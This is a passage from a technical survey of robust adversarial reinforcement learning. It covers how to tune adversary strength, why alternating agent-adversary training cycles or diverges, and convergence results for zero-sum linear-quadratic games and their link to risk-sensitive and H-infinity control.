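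The method takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy for each candidate condition to test whether that condition is feasible. It also checks conditions one at a time, which doesn't ensure that a single policy can handle them all. In the bracing game, each push is feasible with λ = 1, but no policy guarantees an expected return above ½.

Schott and colleagues apply a similar idea state by state. They estimate the return with no disturbance and with the strongest disturbance, then choose a strength at which the agent can still obtain a set share of the difference. They tested this only with false observations on HalfCheetah. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength, while those trained to keep a share of 0.6 did better across the whole range of strengths.

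### Why the training return cannot choose the strength

Agents trained against adversaries of different strengths can't be compared fairly by their returns, because a weaker adversary allows a higher return. In the pushing example, choosing the highest return would select the runner, which scores 9 against light pushes, over the careful walker, which scores 7 against hard ones. But a hard push would reduce the runner's score to 3. A low score is also ambiguous, since it can come from an agent that has learned little or from an adversary that no agent could resist.

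Adjusting the adversary's strength automatically still leaves the designer with a setting to choose. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study penalties that protect agents from false observations. They show that a fixed penalty weight corresponds to a fixed multiplier on a worst-case constraint, and they update the multiplier during training, much as some leader-follower methods adapt their regularization. The designer then has to choose how large a loss under attack to tolerate. With one of their methods on HalfCheetah, the return under attack was 888 for a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 for 20% and 3,769 for 50%. On Walker2d, the same method did best with 10%. A lower tolerance therefore doesn't always produce a more robust agent, and the best tolerance differs between tasks.

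To choose a strength, the designer needs to test every agent on the same perturbations, none of which depend on the adversary it trained with. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, list perturbations that the agent should withstand and divide them into a tuning set and a final test set. The sets should differ in kind, for example changed masses in one and delayed motor commands in the other.
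2. Train agents at a range of strengths, including zero, with several random seeds for each.
3. Score all of them on the tuning set and in the unchanged simulator, and choose a strength by a rule fixed in advance. One such rule is to take the best worst-case score among strengths that lose at most 5% in the unchanged simulator.
4. Train new agents at the chosen strength with new seeds.
5. Run the final tests once and report the results for all of the new agents.

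The final tests have to be separate from those used to choose the agent, because picking the agent with the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good it is. If ten equally good agents have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 100, the highest score will on average be about 154 above their true level. Andam and colleagues screened their candidates with 40 attackers, ran the full evaluation on the remaining candidates, and reported the one that did best. The full evaluation was unusually thorough, with 2,328 attackers per method and task, but using it for selection probably makes the reported returns somewhat too high.

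### Does tuning bring back the designer's prior?

Optimising for the worst case doesn't require assigning probabilities to the kernels, but tuning the adversary's strength seems to give up this advantage. A designer who picks the strength with the best average performance over a grid of masses is in effect using a prior that makes every mass on the grid equally likely. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) makes the prior explicit by fixing a distribution over the possible kernels and maximising the average return under it.

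The method does rely on assumptions, as the objection says, but it always has, because a force limit already determines which kernels count. Tuning on the worst score requires a list of perturbations but not their probabilities. The list sets only the adversary's strength, and the adversary still decides where and when to push.

A stronger form of the objection is that a designer who trusts the list could simply train on it. The results of Zhai and colleagues are a partial answer, since knowing the test conditions was less useful than having a good adversary on three of their four tasks. Training on random masses from the test range was slightly better than training against the constrained adversary on the single pendulum (78.0 against 77.1), but worse on the other three tasks, and much worse on Hopper (22.0 against 38.4).

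The choice of list still matters. If the tuning set in the pushing example contained only light pushes, the procedure would choose the runner. A final test with hard pushes would reveal the mistake, but a designer who then raised the adversary's strength would have used that test for tuning and would need a new one.

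## Why does alternating training miss the equilibrium?

Even with suitable disturbances at a suitable strength, training the agent and the adversary in turn can fail to find the equilibrium. The bracing game is enough to show why. Let *x* be the probability that the robot braces left and *p* the probability that the push comes from the left. The robot's expected return is

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p).

As before, the equilibrium is x = p = ½ and guarantees the robot ½.

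### Cycling between pure policies

Suppose that each player, on its turn, switches to a best response to the other's frozen policy. If the adversary starts at p = 0.6, training runs as follows:

1. The robot always braces left (x = 1), for a return of 0.6.
2. The adversary always pushes from the right (p = 0), and the return drops to 0.
3. The robot always braces right (x = 0), and the return rises to 1.
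4. The adversary always pushes from the left (p = 1), and the return drops to 0.
5. The robot goes back to bracing left, and the cycle repeats.

Every policy the robot adopts has a worst-case return of 0, although the training return is 1 just after each of the robot's turns. Starting at the equilibrium, x = ½, doesn't help, because both pushes are then equally good for the adversary. The adversary may settle on either one, and the robot then moves to that side and stays there until the adversary replies.

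The robot braces left in half its turns and right in the other half, so drawing one of its past policies at random guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. But this relies on the symmetry of the game. If a correct brace against a push from the left earned 4 instead of 1, training would follow the same cycle and the robot would still brace left half the time on average, which guarantees only 0.5. Bracing left one time in five would guarantee 0.8.

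Fictitious play removes this dependence on symmetry. Each player responds to the average of its opponent's past choices, and Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibria in finite zero-sum games. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play on matching pennies, which has the same structure as the bracing game. After 20,000 steps, both players' averages are within 0.0025 of ½. But each player makes a pure choice at every step, repeating it for longer and longer runs before switching, so a designer who keeps only the last policy gets one that guarantees nothing.

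In tasks with many steps, the average has to be a mixed strategy over whole past policies, because averaging the action probabilities in each state can give a worse policy than any of the originals, as in the junction example.

### Gradient steps that circle

RARL takes small steps instead of jumping to a best response. In the bracing game, the return equals ½ + 2(x − ½)(p − ½). Apart from constants, the players are therefore playing

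f(x, y) = xy,

where *x* and *y* now measure how far each player is from its equilibrium choice. The agent raises *f* by changing *x*, and the adversary lowers it by changing *y*. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). A smaller η slows this growth but can't reverse it. For η = 0.1, the factor is 1.00499, and the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps starting from (1, 1).

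In alternating training, the adversary responds to the agent's new value, so y′ = y − ηx′. This keeps x² + y² + ηxy constant, so the players follow a slightly flattened circle around the equilibrium and never reach it. With η = 0.1 and the same start, their distance from it stays between 1.41 and 1.49, and one lap takes about 63 rounds. The players' average does converge to the equilibrium. Summing the agent's updates shows that the average of y over N rounds is the total change in x divided by ηN. After 1,000 rounds, the averages of both x and y are within 0.025 of zero.

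Longer turns do not help either. While the adversary is frozen, *k* steps of size η have the same effect as one step of size kη. If both players take *k* steps per turn, they keep circling as long as kη is below 2 and diverge once it is above 2. For η = 0.1, they diverge if they take more than 20 steps per turn.

One remedy is the extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and apply them from their original position. In Garrido-Merchán's calculation with η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.99504, so the distance falls from 1.41 to 0.52 in 200 steps.

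### A slow agent and a fast adversary

Another remedy is to give the players very different step sizes. Suppose the adversary in the bracing game learns much faster than the robot. While *x* is above ½, the adversary pushes from the right and *x* falls. Soon after *x* passes ½, the adversary switches to the left and *x* rises again. For small steps, *x* eventually swings about ½√(ηₓ/ηₚ) to either side of ½, where ηₓ and ηₚ are the robot's and the adversary's step sizes. If the robot's steps are a hundredth of the adversary's, *x* stays between about 0.45 and 0.55, so each of the robot's policies in that range guarantees at least about 0.45. The adversary's strategy keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

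Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for tasks with many steps. Each player follows its own estimated policy gradient and sees only the states, its own actions and its rewards. If the agent is the slow player, its policies fall short of the best possible worst-case return by at most ε on average over the run, in expectation. The number of episodes required is polynomial in 1/ε and in the quantities that describe the game. The theorem has four main assumptions:

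- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every step ends the episode with at least some fixed probability above zero, which plays the role of discounting.
- Each player stores separate action probabilities for every state and sometimes acts at random.
- The episodes' starting states cover the states that matter. More precisely, against any policy, some best response must not visit any state vastly more often than episodes start there.

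The return is not concave in the agent's policy, but under these assumptions, when one player's policy is fixed, every local optimum for the other is global. The fast adversary therefore stays close to a best response, and the agent improves against nearly its worst case. In the limit, the adversary would respond fully to every change in the agent's policy, as in leader-follower methods.

The step sizes are proportional to ε^10.5 for the agent and ε^6 for the adversary. For ε = 0.1, constants aside, the agent's steps are about 32,000 times smaller than the adversary's. The guarantee covers only the slower player, so the designer must decide in advance to make that player the agent. It holds on average over the run, so it applies to a policy drawn at random from the run but not necessarily to the last one. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether the last policy converges.

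This seems to conflict with the claim in *Taming the Adversary* that training becomes unstable when the adversary converges faster than the agent. But the theorem allows a very long run, in which random actions and broad starting states keep giving the agent useful data. By contrast, a robot learning to walk gets little data about walking if a strong adversary knocks it over at every start.

### What neural networks add

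A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a local optimum need not be a global one, even against a fixed opponent. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a reasonable target for training in this case, called a local minimax point. Suppose the agent chooses *x* to minimise a cost f(x, y) and the adversary chooses *y* to maximise it. At a local minimax point, no small change in *y* raises the cost, and no small change in *x* lowers it once the adversary has made its best small adjustment in reply.

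Gradient training can settle at a point that is not local minimax and can move away from one that is. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, give an example of each:

- For f = 3x² + y² + 4xy, equal simultaneous steps converge to (0, 0). But at x = 0 the cost is y², so the adversary has settled on the least harmful disturbance. If *y* can go up to 1, training shows a cost of 0 where the worst case is 1.
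- For f = −3x² − y² + 4xy, the adversary's best reply is y = 2x, which makes the cost x². The agent should therefore choose x = 0, yet equal steps move away from (0, 0) from almost every start.

A faster adversary corrects both errors. For small steps, the bad point becomes unstable and the good one stable once the adversary's steps are more than three times as large as the agent's. Jin and colleagues prove that no fixed ratio works for every function. But as the ratio grows without limit, the stable points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which the cost has no curvature in some direction of *y*. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) report in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that, in general cases, gradient methods often fail even near minimax points.

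A locally optimal result can still be far from robust. Jin and colleagues use the cost 0.2xy − cos y, with *x* between −1 and 1 and *y* between −2π and 2π. The best choice is x = 0, where disturbances at π and −π are equally harmful and the worst-case cost is 1. If the adversary is near π, though, the agent can lower the cost by reducing *x*, and it does so until x = −1. There, the most harmful disturbance near π gives a cost of 0.39, while one near −π would give 1.65. Even a faster adversary wouldn't find the disturbance near −π, because it would first have to pass through less harmful ones.

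Learning from old data causes a separate problem. Many later versions of RARL use soft actor-critic, which trains its critic on past transitions stored in a replay buffer. Some of these transitions come from an adversary that has since changed. Suppose the robot in the bracing game braces left and right equally often during 1,000 pushes from the left and then 500 from the right. Its critic values bracing left at 0.67 and bracing right at 0.33, so the robot keeps bracing left even though this now fails every time.

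If the buffer keeps all past data, this one-step example is fictitious play, so old data can help the players' average strategies converge. In longer tasks, the critic also uses its own estimates for later states, so an outdated estimate in one state can spread to others. The original RARL largely avoids stale data by collecting a fresh batch for each update, which requires more simulation.

### Steadier critics and gentler adversaries

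Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, try to make the critics more reliable. They give each player a group of critics with different starting weights and randomly chosen activation functions. The value used for training is

average of the critics + β × their standard deviation.

The weight β decays from 1 towards a small value, so the players favour actions with uncertain values early on and rely on the average later. In most experiments, the method builds on the rationality curriculum of Reddi and colleagues.

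Wu and colleagues ran 200 rounds of training with five random seeds on four simulated tasks. Every five rounds they tested the agent without an adversary over a range of masses, frictions and similar parameters. They measured instability as the average percentage drop in score from one test to the next. At the end they recorded each agent's return against a newly trained adversary, as Reddi and colleagues had done.

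| Measure and method | Cartpole swing-up | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average drop (%)** | | | | |
| No adversary | 60.5 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 4.5 |
| RARL | 56.4 | 3.9 | 30.2 | 6.9 |
| Curriculum | 35.7 | 4.5 | 35.6 | 8.7 |
| Curriculum with critic ensemble | 17.4 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 7.7 |
| **Return against a new adversary** | | | | |
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| Curriculum | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
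| Curriculum with critic ensemble | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

The ensemble had the best return against a new adversary on every task, and the smallest drops on all but Cheetah. But training without an adversary was about as unstable as RARL on three of the four tasks, so cycling between the players can't be the main source of these drops. More accurate critics alone can't remove cycling either, since the players in f(x, y) = xy circle even with exact gradients. The accompanying theorem shows that the combined estimate approaches the true value if every critic is unbiased, not that the game converges. Critics trained on old opponents are probably biased.

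*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, makes two other changes. The first penalises differences between the estimates of the two critics in soft actor-critic, because the algorithm uses the lower estimate and so undervalues actions when the two differ widely. The second changes the adversary's reward to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) measures risk, for example how far the robot's torso has sunk below a safe height. This discourages the adversary from keeping the robot in states from which it learns little.

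Against newly trained adversaries, the method averaged 300 on Walker and 310 on Cheetah, compared with 254 and 293 for the curriculum alone. The earlier ensemble scored higher on both (342 and 313), but the newer paper leaves it out of the comparison. On a standing task for Hopper, the new method averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191 over five seeds, so its lead over RARL's 153 is weak evidence that it is better. The effect of the penalty on disagreement was erratic. Ten times the best weight did worse than no penalty on all four tasks, while a hundred times the best weight did better.

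The new reward also means the game is no longer zero-sum, because the agent still maximises *r*. The theorems linking an equilibrium to the robust optimum therefore no longer apply. An adversary that avoids risky states may never expose the agent to its true worst case.

### Regularization moves the equilibrium

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) studies a game in which the adversary controls the traffic around a self-driving car. The adversary incurs a penalty of τ times the KL divergence between its distribution over trajectories and a model of ordinary traffic. As in the earlier game with a KL penalty, the adversary's best response makes dangerous traffic more common but doesn't always produce the worst case.

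The paper proves that exact updates converge to a unique equilibrium value:

1. With the adversary's best reply, the value of an action is a soft minimum of *q* over trajectories, given by the same risk-sensitive formula as in that earlier game. Here *q* is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
2. If two guesses at the state values differ by at most *d*, the corresponding values of *q* differ by at most γd.
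3. Neither the soft minimum over trajectories nor the maximum over the car's actions can enlarge this difference.
4. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The argument also works with an ordinary minimum, as in the robust Bellman equation, so it doesn't show that training converges because of the charge. It also requires both players to solve their problems exactly at every update, whereas the method trains neural networks on estimated returns. In tests with six learning algorithms and five kinds of traffic, cars trained this way crashed in 24% of runs on average, compared with 32% for cars trained on recorded traffic. A moderate temperature of τ = 0.1 worked best. With τ near 0, the adversary was probably too aggressive early in training, and with τ = 5 it was little better than random variation.

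Regularization can stop gradient steps from circling, but they may then converge to a point other than the original equilibrium. For example, f(x, y) = xy has its equilibrium at x = y = 0. Suppose we add a penalty of (τ/2)(y − 1)², which is smallest at y = 1, to the adversary's objective. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, alternating steps converge to x = 0.2, y = 0, and their distance from that point shrinks by about 1% per round. Lowering τ to 0.02 moves the limit to x = 0.02, y = 0, but the distance then shrinks by only 0.1% per round.

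In the bracing game, the shift can lower the robot's worst-case return. Suppose that 80% of ordinary pushes come from the left and the adversary is penalized by τ times the KL divergence from this pattern. The robot's equilibrium policy is then to brace left with probability ½ + 0.69τ, up to a maximum of 1. The true worst-case return of this policy is 0.43 for τ = 0.1 and 0.15 for τ = 0.5, compared with 0.5 at the original equilibrium.

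## What is proved about training in linear-quadratic games?

A linear-quadratic game is a disturbance game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A single equation gives its equilibrium exactly, so researchers can check whether training finds it. Alternating training can still make a stable system unstable, even with exact gradients and tiny steps. Another method provably reaches the equilibrium by letting the adversary respond fully before each update of the agent, but it must start from a policy that already limits the damage the adversary can do.

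### The game and its Riccati equation

The state *x*, the agent's action *u* and the disturbance *w* are vectors, and the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where A, B and D are fixed matrices. Each step costs the agent xᵀQx + uᵀRu − c²|w|², where the matrices Q and R set the weights on the state and the action. The agent minimises the total cost over an endless run, without discounting, and the adversary maximises it. Nothing limits the size of *w*. The disturbance strength depends only on the price c², which control theorists usually write as γ².

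A one-dimensional example has the dynamics x′ = x + u + w and the cost x² + u² − 5w² per step. Suppose that the total cost from state *x* is Px² when both players play optimally, where *P* is now a number and not a kernel. Working through one step determines *P*:

1. Let y = x + u be the next state before the push. The adversary maximises P(y + w)² − 5w². If *P* is below 5, its best push is w = Py/(5 − P), which makes the future cost Uy² with U = 5P/(5 − P). If *P* is above 5, a larger push is always better and the cost has no upper limit.
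2. The agent minimises x² + u² + U(x + u)². Its best action is u = −Kx with K = U/(1 + U), and the resulting cost is (1 + K)x².
3. This cost must equal Px², so P = 1 + U/(1 + U), which simplifies to P² − P − 1.25 = 0.

The positive solution is P ≈ 1.725, so K ≈ 0.725. Without an adversary, the same calculation gives P ≈ 1.618 and K ≈ 0.618. The adversary therefore makes the agent correct deviations more strongly.

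With vectors and matrices, these steps lead to the game Riccati equation,

P = Q + AᵀPΛ⁻¹A, where Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − c⁻²DDᵀ)P,

and the agent's equilibrium policy is u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀPΛ⁻¹A. The condition P < 5 becomes the requirement that the matrix c²I − DᵀPD have only positive eigenvalues. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, call this condition almost necessary in tasks with a fixed number of steps, because a negative eigenvalue at any step lets the adversary raise the cost without limit.

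In the example, the condition holds for every price above 2. The equilibrium policy is *K* ≈ 0.823 at a price of 3, and *K* approaches 1 as the price falls towards 2. Below 2, every policy has an infinite worst-case cost.

### Which policies have a finite worst case?

Under the policy u = −Kx, the undisturbed state changes by a factor of 1 − K per step, so any K between 0 and 2 is stable. The worst-case cost is finite over a much smaller range, from 0.5 to about 1.275. These limits follow from the system's gain when the output includes both the state and the action. For K up to 1, a constant disturbance is the worst. A constant disturbance of 1 moves the state to 1/K, so the gain is √(1 + K²)/K. For larger K, the worst disturbance changes direction at every step, and the gain is √(1 + K²)/(2 − K).

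The total cost is the squared size of the output minus five times the squared size of the disturbance. If the gain is above √5 ≈ 2.236, some disturbance causes more cost than the adversary pays for it, and the adversary can scale it up indefinitely. The table gives the cost of several policies from x = 1:

| K | Gain | Cost without disturbance | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.48 | 2.14 | infinite |
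| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| 0.618 (best without an adversary) | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| 0.725 (equilibrium) | 1.70 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.61 | 4.33 | infinite |

The limit on the gain links the game to H-infinity control. By the small-gain argument, a policy that keeps the gain below *c* also keeps the real system stable under any model error with a gain of at most 1/c. The equilibrium policy meets this limit, but it doesn't minimize the gain, as K = 1 does, because the game balances robustness against cost.

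### How alternating training destabilizes the system

Suppose that training starts at K = 0.3, which is stable, and that the adversary learns a policy w = Lx. The cost from x = 1 is then

(1.09 − 5L²) / (1 − (0.7 + L)²).

This is 2.1 for *L* = 0, 4.7 for *L* = 0.2 and 33.6 for *L* = 0.29. It grows without limit as *L* approaches 0.3, where the state stops shrinking. The adversary therefore has no best response, and each improvement moves *L* closer to 0.3. The gradient also grows, so any fixed step size eventually takes *L* past 0.3 and makes the system unstable.

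Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found this failure by applying RARL's alternating scheme to linear-quadratic games. They used exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise as the cause. Their main example is

x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with cost x² + u² − 2.0736w².

The equilibrium policy is K ≈ −5.50, which is negative because the action enters the dynamics with a minus sign. In the first test, the agent started at K = −4.6. This policy is stable without disturbance, but its disturbance gain is too high for the penalty on disturbances. With the agent's policy held fixed, the adversary's updates led directly to instability, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

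The second test started at K = −6.6, where the adversary does have a best response, w ≈ 2.56x. The adversary found it within its 100 updates. But when the agent then trained against the frozen adversary, the agent's updates led to instability, again even with tiny steps if they continued long enough.

This happens because the frozen adversary's penalty at each step is 2.0736 × 2.56²x², or about 13.6x², while the state adds only x² to the agent's cost. The penalty is subtracted from the agent's cost, so a large state can lower the agent's total. That total falls without limit as *K* rises towards −2.92, where the state stops shrinking. Alternating training here leaves the region in which the total cost is finite, and learning cannot continue, whereas in the bracing game it circles the equilibrium.

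Starting closer to the equilibrium can avoid both problems. In the earlier example with a price of 5, suppose the players start from the policy that is optimal without an adversary and alternate exact best responses. The agent's *K* goes from 0.618 to 0.764, 0.712 and 0.729, and settles at 0.725. Starting from *K* = 1.27, which also has a finite worst case, the same procedure fails on the agent's first turn.

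### The double-loop algorithm

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy starts from a policy that meets their robust-stability condition. The policy must be stable without disturbance, and the Riccati equation for that fixed policy must have a solution that satisfies the eigenvalue condition. The robust-stability condition is equivalent to a gain below the limit set by the disturbance penalty, so in the example with a penalty of 5, *K* must lie strictly between 0.5 and 1.275. The adversary then has a unique best response among the linear policies that keep the system stable.

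The algorithm has an inner loop for the adversary and an outer loop for the agent:

1. Start from a policy *K* that meets the robust-stability condition.
2. Hold *K* fixed, start the adversary at w = 0, and train it until it reaches its best response.
3. Change *K* by a single step that lowers the cost against this response.
4. Return to step 2, and train the adversary again.

Both players follow the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that describes which states the system visits.

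Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that, in this algorithm, the adversary converges to its best response at a linear rate, meaning that its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. They also prove that the agent's policy continues to meet the robust-stability condition after every update if the step size is below a stated bound. Finally, they prove that the agent's policy converges to the equilibrium, with its error shrinking in proportion to 1/N after *N* updates. In the example with a penalty of 5, using the largest step size the bound allows, *K* goes from 0.55 to 0.762, then 0.726 and 0.725.

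The second result is harder to prove than it may seem because the worst-case cost can stay finite up to the edge of the safe region. At K = 0.5 it is 2.5, but just below 0.5 it is infinite. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost tends to infinity as a policy approaches instability, so any method that keeps lowering the cost stays in the stable region. In robust problems with several dimensions, an ordinary gradient step can lower the average cost over starting states and still leave the safe region. A small enough natural gradient step keeps the policy in the safe region because it never raises the worst-case cost from any starting state.

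Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) had earlier reversed the loops in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, training the agent fully in the inner loop and updating the adversary in the outer one. They showed that the points where training can stop are equilibria, although the cost is not convex in the agent's policy or concave in the adversary's. Their proof required moving the adversary's policy back into a permitted set after each update. With the agent in the outer loop, Zhang, Hu and Başar don't need this step, and every intermediate policy of the agent is robust.

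Their simulations also cover methods that take less computation than the double loop. When the starting policy met the robust-stability condition, training often worked with one adversary update per agent update, and even with simultaneous updates of equal size. Training circles in the game f(x, y) = xy, which has no curvature in either player's choice. At the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game, however, any change by one player alone worsens that player's result, and this curvature damps the circling. Some runs with several adversary updates per agent update still failed from a starting policy that met the condition, while some runs from a policy that didn't meet it succeeded. The condition is therefore sufficient for the double loop to work, but neither sufficient nor necessary for the methods that take less computation.

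The designer can repair a bad starting policy by first training it without an adversary to reduce the gain. Zhang, Hu and Başar estimated how the gain changes with *K* by evaluating the gain at two nearby values of *K*, then moved *K* in the direction that lowers the gain. In their one-dimensional system, this moved the failing policy at *K* = −4.6 into the safe region, after which single alternating updates converged quickly. In a larger example, all three update schemes converged after the repair. They did not prove that the repair always succeeds.

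### The reviewers' doubts

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published four reviews of the paper. The most critical reviewer objected that the robust-stability condition makes a difficult term in the proof easy to handle, and wanted assumptions about the system's matrices instead. This reviewer also found no rigorous proof that the condition is necessary, and complained that the main text cited a standing assumption but stated it only in the supplement.

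The double loop needs the adversary to have a best response, which requires roughly the stated condition. In the example with a penalty of 5, the adversary has no best response from K = 0.3. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the adversary can raise the cost without limit outside the safe set and its boundary. The objection that the condition is unnecessary does hold for other algorithms, because the simulations include successful runs from policies that violate it.

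Another reviewer pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare, and asked why anyone who knows the matrices would not use classical robust control. When the matrices are known, solving the Riccati equation is simpler than training, so the theorem is useful mainly as a test of the training method and as a step towards methods that learn without the matrices. A third reviewer called the slow guaranteed rate of convergence a major weakness, because the faster variant, a Gauss-Newton update, seemed to need a known model. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer acknowledged concerns about limited novelty but judged the instability result and its remedy sufficient for publication.

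### Learning without the matrices

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replace exact gradients with estimates from simulated runs. They add a small random change to a player's policy, run the simulator and record the cost. They then average many such changes, each weighted by its cost, to estimate the gradient. The simulator must let the adversary inject disturbances, but the learner doesn't need to know the matrices.

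Training provably converges for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The inner loop needs a number of samples proportional to about 1/ε² to bring the adversary's cost within ε of its best response. The outer loop needs about 1/ε⁵ to bring the average squared gradient over the run down to ε. It needs more samples because a sampling error could push the agent out of the safe region, so every estimate must be accurate. With high probability, every update stays within a slightly smaller region inside the safe one.

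Zhang, Zhang and colleagues simulated a system with three state variables and only five steps, but estimating one adversary gradient still took a million samples, and estimating one agent gradient in a separate test took 500,000. The double loop converged in these tests. Three schemes that need less computation diverged with exact gradients and step sizes below 2 × 10⁻⁸: plain alternation, an adversary with steps a thousand times larger than the agent's, and ten adversary updates per agent update. However, the researchers relaxed the requirement on the starting policy for these runs, so the runs don't show that the schemes fail from a robustly stable start.

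The convergence guarantee is for an average over the run, so it does not establish how good the final policy is. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, 2023) proves convergence for the final policy and reduces the number of samples required.

### The link to risk-sensitive control

The equilibrium policy also solves a problem that has no adversary. Suppose that *w* is random Gaussian noise and the agent minimises

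(2/β) log E[ exp( (β/2) × total cost ) ],

where the total cost is the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over a fixed number of steps. As in the earlier risk-sensitive MDP, a larger β gives more weight to costly runs. If β = 1/c², the best policy is the same as in the game.

The one-dimensional example shows where the equivalence comes from. Let the noise have variance 1 and let the future cost be P(y + w)², as in step 1 of the earlier calculation. Then

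(2/β) log E[ exp( (β/2) P(y + w)² ) ] = Py²/(1 − βP) − (1/β) log(1 − βP).

For β = 1/5, the first term on the right is 5Py²/(5 − P), which equals the future cost under the adversary's best push. The second term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. The expectation is finite only if P is below 5, the same condition as in the game. This is the Gaussian case of the earlier equivalence between a KL penalty and risk sensitivity.

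Because the two problems are equivalent, an algorithm for either also solves the other. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) solves the risk-sensitive problem by training an actor and a critic on the equivalent game, because the exponential in the risk-sensitive objective makes policy gradients awkward to derive. The nested algorithm needs no model and provably converges to the equilibrium at a sublinear rate.

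*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) proves faster convergence for a double loop with Newton updates. Each outer update shrinks the gap between the policy's worst-case cost and the equilibrium cost by at least a constant factor, which depends on the starting policy. The paper also bounds the number of inner updates needed for a given accuracy. This bound is the same for every policy the outer loop visits, so the inner loop doesn't keep getting longer as training proceeds.

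In practice, training never computes the inner solution exactly. Cui and colleagues treat the resulting errors as disturbances to the learning process and prove that small errors leave the policy close to the equilibrium. In their data-driven version, they collect one set of runs under exploratory policies and use those data for every update. The updates don't require known matrices, which partly addresses the reviewer's concern that fast updates would require a model. The data must vary enough to separate the effects of the state, the action and the disturbance. The method also needs a robust starting policy, which Cui and colleagues find by first estimating the matrices from data.

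### Results from 2026

*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the agent minimises a bound on its average cost under random noise while keeping the gain below a limit. The paper proves that every point where the gradient is zero is globally optimal, even though the problem isn't convex, so a gradient method can't get stuck at a poor local solution. It can still step outside the gain limit, so the choice of update matters.

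In *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, Wu, Zhu and Su (2026) rewrite the Riccati equation so that its only unknowns are the two players' policies. Their method produces the same sequence of policies as an existing method that updates both players at once, but uses much less computation and memory. They also show that data can determine the policies uniquely without determining the cost matrix *P*. They tested the method on frequency regulation in a power system.

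In *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026), the learner estimates the unknown dynamics during play. It keeps a set of models that fit the data and selects one for which the Riccati equation has a suitable solution. The paper bounds the accumulated loss from not knowing the dynamics at the start. The proof assumes that the data remain varied enough throughout, and the paper leaves a rigorous justification to future work.

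### What carries over to nonlinear systems?

These failures rule out any general theorem that alternating training converges from every stable starting policy, because it can fail even in one dimension with exact gradients. They don't show how often neural-network training fails for the same reason. RARL also limits the adversary's force, so the adversary can't scale up a push indefinitely. A limited push can still cause runaway growth if the agent's own actions are limited, as in the earlier system, where the agent couldn't recover once |x| exceeded 5.

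The disturbance must also be penalized or limited in nonlinear tasks. *Taming the Adversary* points out that without either, an adversary can make the cost arbitrarily high by making its disturbances larger.

Some of the positive results also apply to smooth nonlinear systems near an operating point, such as a pole balanced upright. Such a system is almost linear there, and the small remaining error can be treated as part of the disturbance. The equilibrium policy tolerates disturbances that depend nonlinearly on the state, so it can keep the real system stable close to that point. The argument doesn't cover a robot that has already fallen over or the abrupt impacts of walking.

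The convergence theorems suggest that similar training could work for neural networks, but they don't prove it. They rely on every stopping point being an equilibrium and on the adversary finding its best response, and neural networks guarantee neither. A designer might still borrow the procedure by first training the agent to withstand moderate disturbances, then giving the adversary many updates for each small update of the agent. The wider approach has some experimental support. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applied training based on H-infinity control to a quadrotor and reported that the quadrotor stayed stable under various disturbances, though such tests cover only the disturbances tried.

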